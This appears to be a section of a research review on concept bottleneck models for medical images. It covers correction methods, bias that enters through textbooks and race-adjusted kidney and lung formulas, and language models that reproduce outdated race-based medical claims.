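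For each wrong diagnosis, an algorithm ranks the concepts by how strongly they affect the score of the correct class. It sets the top concept to "present" or "absent", then tries combinations of the top two, the top three and so on, until the model gives the right answer. The altered concept scores and the correct diagnosis become a new training example for the label predictor, while the image encoder stays unchanged.

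| Test set | Ordinary model | CBM | CBM after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, similar patients, accuracy (%) | 89.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Ultrasound, different patients, accuracy (%) | 73.0 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Chest X-rays, five findings, accuracy (%) | 53.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |

The gain on the different patients amounts to about eight of 644 images, and AUROC did not change. A small gain is expected from this design. The algorithm stops as soon as the model's prediction is correct, so the model already classifies every new training example correctly. Training on these examples mostly increases the model's confidence in predictions it would have made anyway.

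The algorithm also looks for concept values that produce the right diagnosis, and these may not match the image. If it corrects a diagnosis by marking a solid component as present in a scan that has none, the label predictor learns from a false description. Clinical experts reviewed predictions and interventions on the different patients, but the paper reports no figures for how often they agreed. A radiologist who corrected the concepts from the image would provide better examples, but this would take much more time.

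### What each correction needs

| Correction | Expert | Data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Picks out the unwanted concept | None | A linear model may lose the whole class |
| Deletion and steered retraining | Picks out the unwanted concept | The original training images, preferably with exceptions to the confounder | Unstable results |
| Rescaling concept scores | Not needed | Four or eight labelled images per class from the new site | Misread concepts stay misread |
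| Adaptation to guessed labels | Not needed | Unlabelled images from the new site | Wrong guesses, and new shortcuts |
| Learning from corrected mistakes | Can check the corrections | Labelled images the model gets wrong | Corrections that do not match the image |

A hospital that can label 20 blood cells has a better option than one with only unlabelled images, and labelling them takes much less work than annotating 11 concepts per cell. Labelled images also let the hospital check whether a correction has helped. Without them, it could not have known which Camelyon17 model improved and which got worse.

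These results are a reason not to treat a prior fixed in advance as final. He and colleagues also trained versions of their models with the clinical knowledge that Pang and colleagues had used. Before any adjustment, this knowledge lowered F1 on the new datasets in four of six comparisons, with the largest drop, from 27.1% to 10.2%, for ResNet34 on RaabinWBC. These appear to be single runs, and Pang and colleagues found gains with other networks. Still, the results show that a ranking made from one laboratory's images can fail at another.

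A fixed prior could limit what a later correction can change. A rule that land concepts must have no weight would have blocked the new shortcut CONDA learned when it refitted its label predictor. Similarly, when a medical model adapts to wrongly guessed labels, a table of signs could stop it from learning that an irregular border counts against melanoma. None of these studies tested adaptation with an expert's constraints still in force.

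## Biases in textbooks, articles and language models

Medical knowledge can be wrong for some patients from the start if the textbook, article or language model it comes from mainly describes other people. This bias can enter a CBM through its list of concepts, the weights that link concepts to diagnoses, or the labelled images used to train the concept predictor.

### Redness on light and dark skin

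Redness is a standard sign of inflammation, but inflamed dark skin may look purple, grey or darker brown, and the change can be hard to see. *Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks*, a 2026 audit, lists inflammation and erythema (redness) among the symptoms that look different on darker skin. Missing these signs can be dangerous. *Inclusive Medical Literature* retells a case from the dermatologist Jenna Lester, in which a patient of colour with toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, waited for hours in an emergency room because the rash lacked the expected redness.

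Suppose a CBM has to detect inflamed skin using visible redness as its only concept, and half of all patients have inflamed skin. The figures below are invented.

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Inflamed skin that looks red | 90% | 30% |
| Other skin that looks red | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of inflammation if no redness is visible | 10% | 44% |

The first problem comes from the concept list. If a textbook describes inflammation only as red, a developer who relies on it will list redness as a concept but not purple or darkened skin. Redness, the only listed sign of inflammation, is absent in 70% of the dark-skinned patients with inflammation.

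Numerical weights make this bias worse. In a source based on light skin, the absence of redness divides the odds of inflammation by nine, but on dark skin it should divide them by only about 1.3. If the odds were even beforehand, a dark-skinned patient without visible redness would therefore be given a 10% probability of inflammation instead of 44%. A table like KnoBo's, which records only whether a concept counts for or against a diagnosis, would contain no error here, because redness counts in favour of inflammation in both groups.

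A more balanced source would not solve this either. If half the patients it described had dark skin, its figures would imply a 31% chance of inflammation for anyone without visible redness. That is still too low for patients with dark skin and three times too high for those with light skin. No single weight for redness suits both groups, so the model needs another concept, such as "darker or more purple than the surrounding skin".

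The concept predictor can add a further error. For example, if it learned mostly from light skin and detects 90% of visible redness there but only half of it on dark skin, it will correctly detect redness in 81% of inflamed light-skinned patients and 15% of inflamed dark-skinned ones. Checking its accuracy may not reveal the gap, because the test labels will contain the same mistakes if the people who labelled the images also overlooked redness on dark skin.

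### Skin tones in textbooks

Louie and Wilkes (2018), in *Representations of race and skin tone in medical textbook imagery*, coded 4,146 images from four anatomy and physical examination textbooks that top medical schools assign. The people shown roughly matched the US population by race (62.5% White, 20.4% Black and 17.0% other people of colour), but 74.5% had light skin, 21% medium and only 4.5% dark. More than three-quarters of the images of Black people must therefore have shown light or medium skin, so counting only race would have missed the shortage of dark skin. The share of dark skin ranged from under 1% in one atlas to 5% in *Gray's Anatomy for Students*, according to the University of Toronto, and the books had almost no images of six common cancers on dark skin.

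*Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning* (Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automates the counting of skin tones in teaching materials. The software finds photographs of skin in a document, masks clothing and background, and uses the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), to classify the skin as light (I to IV) or dark (V and VI). In each of four dermatology textbooks, dark skin made up at most 10.5% of the skin images. The software took minutes, while an earlier hand count of the same books took more than 100 hours. The masking was fairly rough, with about 70% of pixels matching an expert's outlines, but the hand labels for these books also showed a shortage of dark skin.

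Later audits have used the ten-tone Monk scale. The German nursing audit applied it to the current editions of ten textbooks, and *Analysis of the representation of skin tone diversity amongst medical resources* applied it to teaching images of three rheumatic diseases that affect the skin.

These audits all examined pictures, but KnoBo builds its concept lists from text, so the published percentages are only indirect evidence about the bias in a concept list. A book might explain in words how inflammation looks on dark skin despite having few photographs of it, or describe inflammation only as red despite having many. A more direct audit would record, for each visible sign in a book, whether the text describes its appearance on dark skin. The shortage of pictures matters more for a concept predictor that learns from such images, or for a concept list written by a doctor who trained on them.

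### Race in kidney and lung formulas

Some racial claims remained in medical formulas for decades before professional societies removed them. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The first widely used formula, from 1999, included race on the grounds that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", as *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* recounts. The 2009 version multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, and a 2021 revision dropped the factor, according to *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*.

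Under the 2009 formula, a blood test that gave a White patient a kidney-function estimate of 55 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex an estimate of 64. An estimate that stays below 60 is a standard criterion for chronic kidney disease, so only the White patient would have met it. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* projects that widespread use of a race-free formula will lead to 434,000 new diagnoses among Black people and move another 584,000 Black patients to a more advanced stage.

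The factor of 1.159 worked like a parameter prior, because experts fixed it in advance and doctors applied it to every Black patient. A CBM for kidney disease that took its weights from a guideline published in 2015 would have included the same factor.

The history of lung tests is less clear-cut. Spirometry compares how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Race-specific formulas expected less from Black patients, so a low result could count as normal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, describe how the advice changed. In a 1990 survey of 181 North American laboratories, 53% made no ethnic correction. The American and European lung societies began to recommend race-specific formulas in 2005, and now recommend a single race-averaged formula developed in 2022.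 *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* dates the American society's change to April 2023. A model built from medical documents would therefore learn a different rule depending on the documents' dates.

The same adjustment can also help or harm depending on its use. A 1978 US workplace rule required it so that employers would not reject Black applicants because of their lung readings, but in a clinic it could hide disease. Two medical societies have kept race in their calculators, one for chest surgery and one for fracture risk, because they judged that removing it would make the results unfairly inaccurate for underserved groups. A developer can't settle such disputes by deleting every mention of race from the source documents.

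Removing race also leaves assumptions in place. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using the new lung formula amounts to assuming that 62% of the average gap in lung function between Black and White adults came from harmful exposures such as pollution. They also cite studies in which image models predicted a patient's race from chest X-rays, where people can see no sign of it. A CBM with no racial concept could therefore still use race if its concept scores leak information about it.

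Old rules can persist in medical records after a professional society changes its advice. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight algorithms revised to remove race since 2020. They explain that a web calculator can be changed overnight, but the new lung formula requires investment in laboratories.

KnoBo's questions cover only findings visible in an image, so neither formula could have entered its lists directly. But BM25, the ranking function that selects its documents, does not use publication dates, so an outdated description of a visible sign can rank as high as a current one.

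### What language models repeat

Choosing better documents would not remove every outdated claim, because a language model also uses what it learned in training. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, between May and August 2023. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race.

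All four models gave some race-based answers on kidney and lung function and described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and White people. None said that White people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have corrected the best-known falsehoods but left more technical ones in place. Race-based answers on kidney function appeared even when the question did not mention race, while those on lung function appeared only when it did. Answers to the same question also varied between runs, so a single test could have missed the problem.

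Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the size of the bias. They asked three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 simulated patients, then fitted the models' answers with a formula of the same form as the official one.

| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 |
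| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |
| 2021 formula | none |

GPT-4 reproduced the retired factor almost exactly. Han and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, the same version that generated KnoBo's concepts. Their result shows that this version had learned at least one outdated racial rule and applied it without being asked for a formula, but it does not show that KnoBo's questions about X-rays and skin are biased.

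The same study also gives a reason to check tables of signs like KnoBo's. When Han and colleagues asked the models to estimate the risk of heart disease, most factors had the same sign in all three models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro treated high levels of uric acid as lowering the risk, although medical research links them to higher risk. A developer who took the signs from that model alone could have built the mistake into the label predictor.

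These models date from 2023 and 2024, and tests of newer ones have mostly examined whether they treat patients differently by race. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) found no significant racial differences in the accuracy of GPT-5's diagnoses from text, and a combined four for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chance alone would produce about five significant differences in the 108 comparisons across the three models.

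Young (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain and found much larger differences between models than between patients. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. The choice of language model could therefore matter more to someone building a CBM than any racial bias within one model.

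A model that treats patients equally in such tests may still repeat outdated claims. For example, it could diagnose Black and White patients equally well but describe inflammation only as red. As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated Omiye and colleagues' nine questions on the latest models.

### KnoBo's questions and filters

The two medical students who reviewed KnoBo's lists did not rate whether a question would work equally well on all skin tones. Yang and colleagues compared the sources of the lists by accuracy and diversity, but their measure of diversity does not reflect the range of patients the questions suit.

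One question the students marked as irrelevant was "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?", which is about the confounder in KnoBo's body-site test. But a dermatologist might reasonably have kept it, because a lesion's location affects which diseases are likely. Location became misleading only because of how the researchers selected the images, so checking whether questions are medically relevant would not reliably remove ones like this.

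KnoBo's accuracy on this test fell by 21.9 points when the confounder was reversed, the largest drop in its five skin tests. Such a drop would be expected if the label predictor used a question about location. But the concept list used in this test may not have contained such a question, and scores for other concepts, such as sun damage, could also reveal the body site. The project's code repository, *KnoBo*, has a folder for the concept lists, so another group could delete any location questions, retrain the linear layer and see whether the drop shrinks.

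KnoBo's filters may also remove concepts that matter mainly for dark skin. One filter drops questions with too few examples in the image descriptions, which for skin cover 56,590 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Tadesse and colleagues note that earlier analyses found too little dark skin in curated dermatology datasets, including one from this source. If 2% of the images showed dark skin and a sign appeared in 5% of those, there would be about 57 positive examples, whereas KnoBo looks for up to 1,000 likely positives per concept.

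A rare sign that passed this filter could still fail the next one, which keeps the questions with the most accurate concept predictors. The accuracy filter can also keep a concept whose predictor works only on light skin. If a redness predictor were right for 95% of light-skinned patients and 50% of dark-skinned ones, its overall accuracy in the same collection would be 94%.

The instructions for writing questions also favor questions that leave out skin tone. GPT-4 has to keep each question "concise and not too specific" so that it applies to many cases, and the instructions do not mention skin tone. "Is the lesion red?" fits them better than a question about how redness looks on dark skin. Developers could easily change the instructions, for example by asking how a finding looks on every skin tone. They would also need enough images of dark skin to train the new concept predictors, and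 those images are much harder to get.

### The skin-colour test

KnoBo's test with skin colour as the confounder seems the natural place to look for this kind of bias. LaBo scored 78.9% out of distribution on that test and KnoBo scored 75.8%. The difference is only eight of the 260 test images, so it does not show that LaBo is better.

The test is also a weak guide to performance on dark skin. Yang and colleagues counted Fitzpatrick type I as light and types III, IV and V as dark. Type VI, the darkest, does not appear. Tadesse and colleagues would have classed types III and IV as light.

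A more basic problem is that a model with a high OOD score could still detect cancer better on one skin colour than on another. The score shows only that the model did not rely heavily on skin colour to separate the classes.

A fair comparison between skin colours needs a training set in which skin colour and diagnosis are unrelated. Reporting the OOD accuracy separately for each colour would not be enough, because all the dark-skinned patients in the OOD test set belong to one class and a low score for them could simply mean that class is harder to recognise. Combining the ID and OOD images would give about 130 images of each combination of class and colour. But the confounder would raise accuracy on the ID images and lower it on the OOD ones, which could hide any effect of bias in the documents.

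### What an audit can find

Defenders of knowledge-based CBMs can reply that people can inspect these models for bias. Every concept has a name and every weight is visible, and KnoBo also gives the document and sentence behind each question. An ordinary network has no list of questions in which someone could find one about the extremities. Being able to inspect a model could be useful in the United States. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues explain that federal rules have required hospitals and clinicians since May 2025 to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination caused by tools that support decisions about patients.

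Citations help most when knowledge has gone out of date. If a rule about kidney function cites an article from 2009, an auditor can see the date, look up the current guideline and replace the rule. The same rule from a language model without documents would have no date. Retrieving documents is worthwhile for this purpose, even though it hardly improved KnoBo's accuracy.

Auditors may still overlook a problem that is visible in a model's answers. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) put the nine questions of Omiye and colleagues to Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2, and had five experts in health equity rate each answer. Some answers recommended kidney calculators with the racial factor over newer ones without it, and most of the raters did not flag these answers as biased. The method's developers concluded that it may be less sensitive than they wanted. With a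 checklist of withdrawn formulas, the experts would probably have caught the error.

Language models may be able to screen thousands of retrieved passages for harmful race-based reasoning before a doctor reads the ones they flag. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* uses 167 medical answers to test whether a model can recognize such reasoning, and reports results for 13 models. The lab marks the test as saturated, which suggests that the best models now do about as well on it as the test can measure.

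But an auditor can't find a missing concept by reading only the list. In the redness example, "visible redness" is a valid finding, the textbook sentence behind it is accurate for many patients, and the concept's weight has the right sign. An auditor could approve all three, and the model could still miss inflammation on dark skin. The auditor needs to compare the list with another source, such as a dermatology text on darker skin. KnoBo's developers could also publish the 50 or so questions that their last filter removed, which would show whether any described signs specific to dark skin.

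A reader of the list also can't tell whether the concept predictor fails on one group. Checking that requires test images from each group, with concepts labeled by people who know how the finding looks on that group's skin. The same images can indirectly reveal a missing concept. If an expert corrects all the concept scores and the model still misses many inflamed patients with dark skin, the problem is in the list or the weights. If the corrections fix the diagnoses, the problem is in the concept predictor.

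How much a source's bias affects a CBM's diagnoses is still unknown. Yang and colleagues changed the source of the concepts, and Pang and colleagues randomised the clinical ranking, but neither study varied how biased the knowledge was and measured accuracy for different groups of patients. Researchers could do this by building two concept lists with the same method, one from texts that describe findings on all skin tones and one from texts that describe them only on light skin. They would then train a model with each list on the same images and compare how many cancers each model detected on each skin type, including type VI.

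The experiment would need far more images of dark skin than KnoBo's skin-colour test had. Researchers would need about 290 cancers in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% on light skin to 70% on dark skin. KnoBo's test had 260 images in total, half of them benign.
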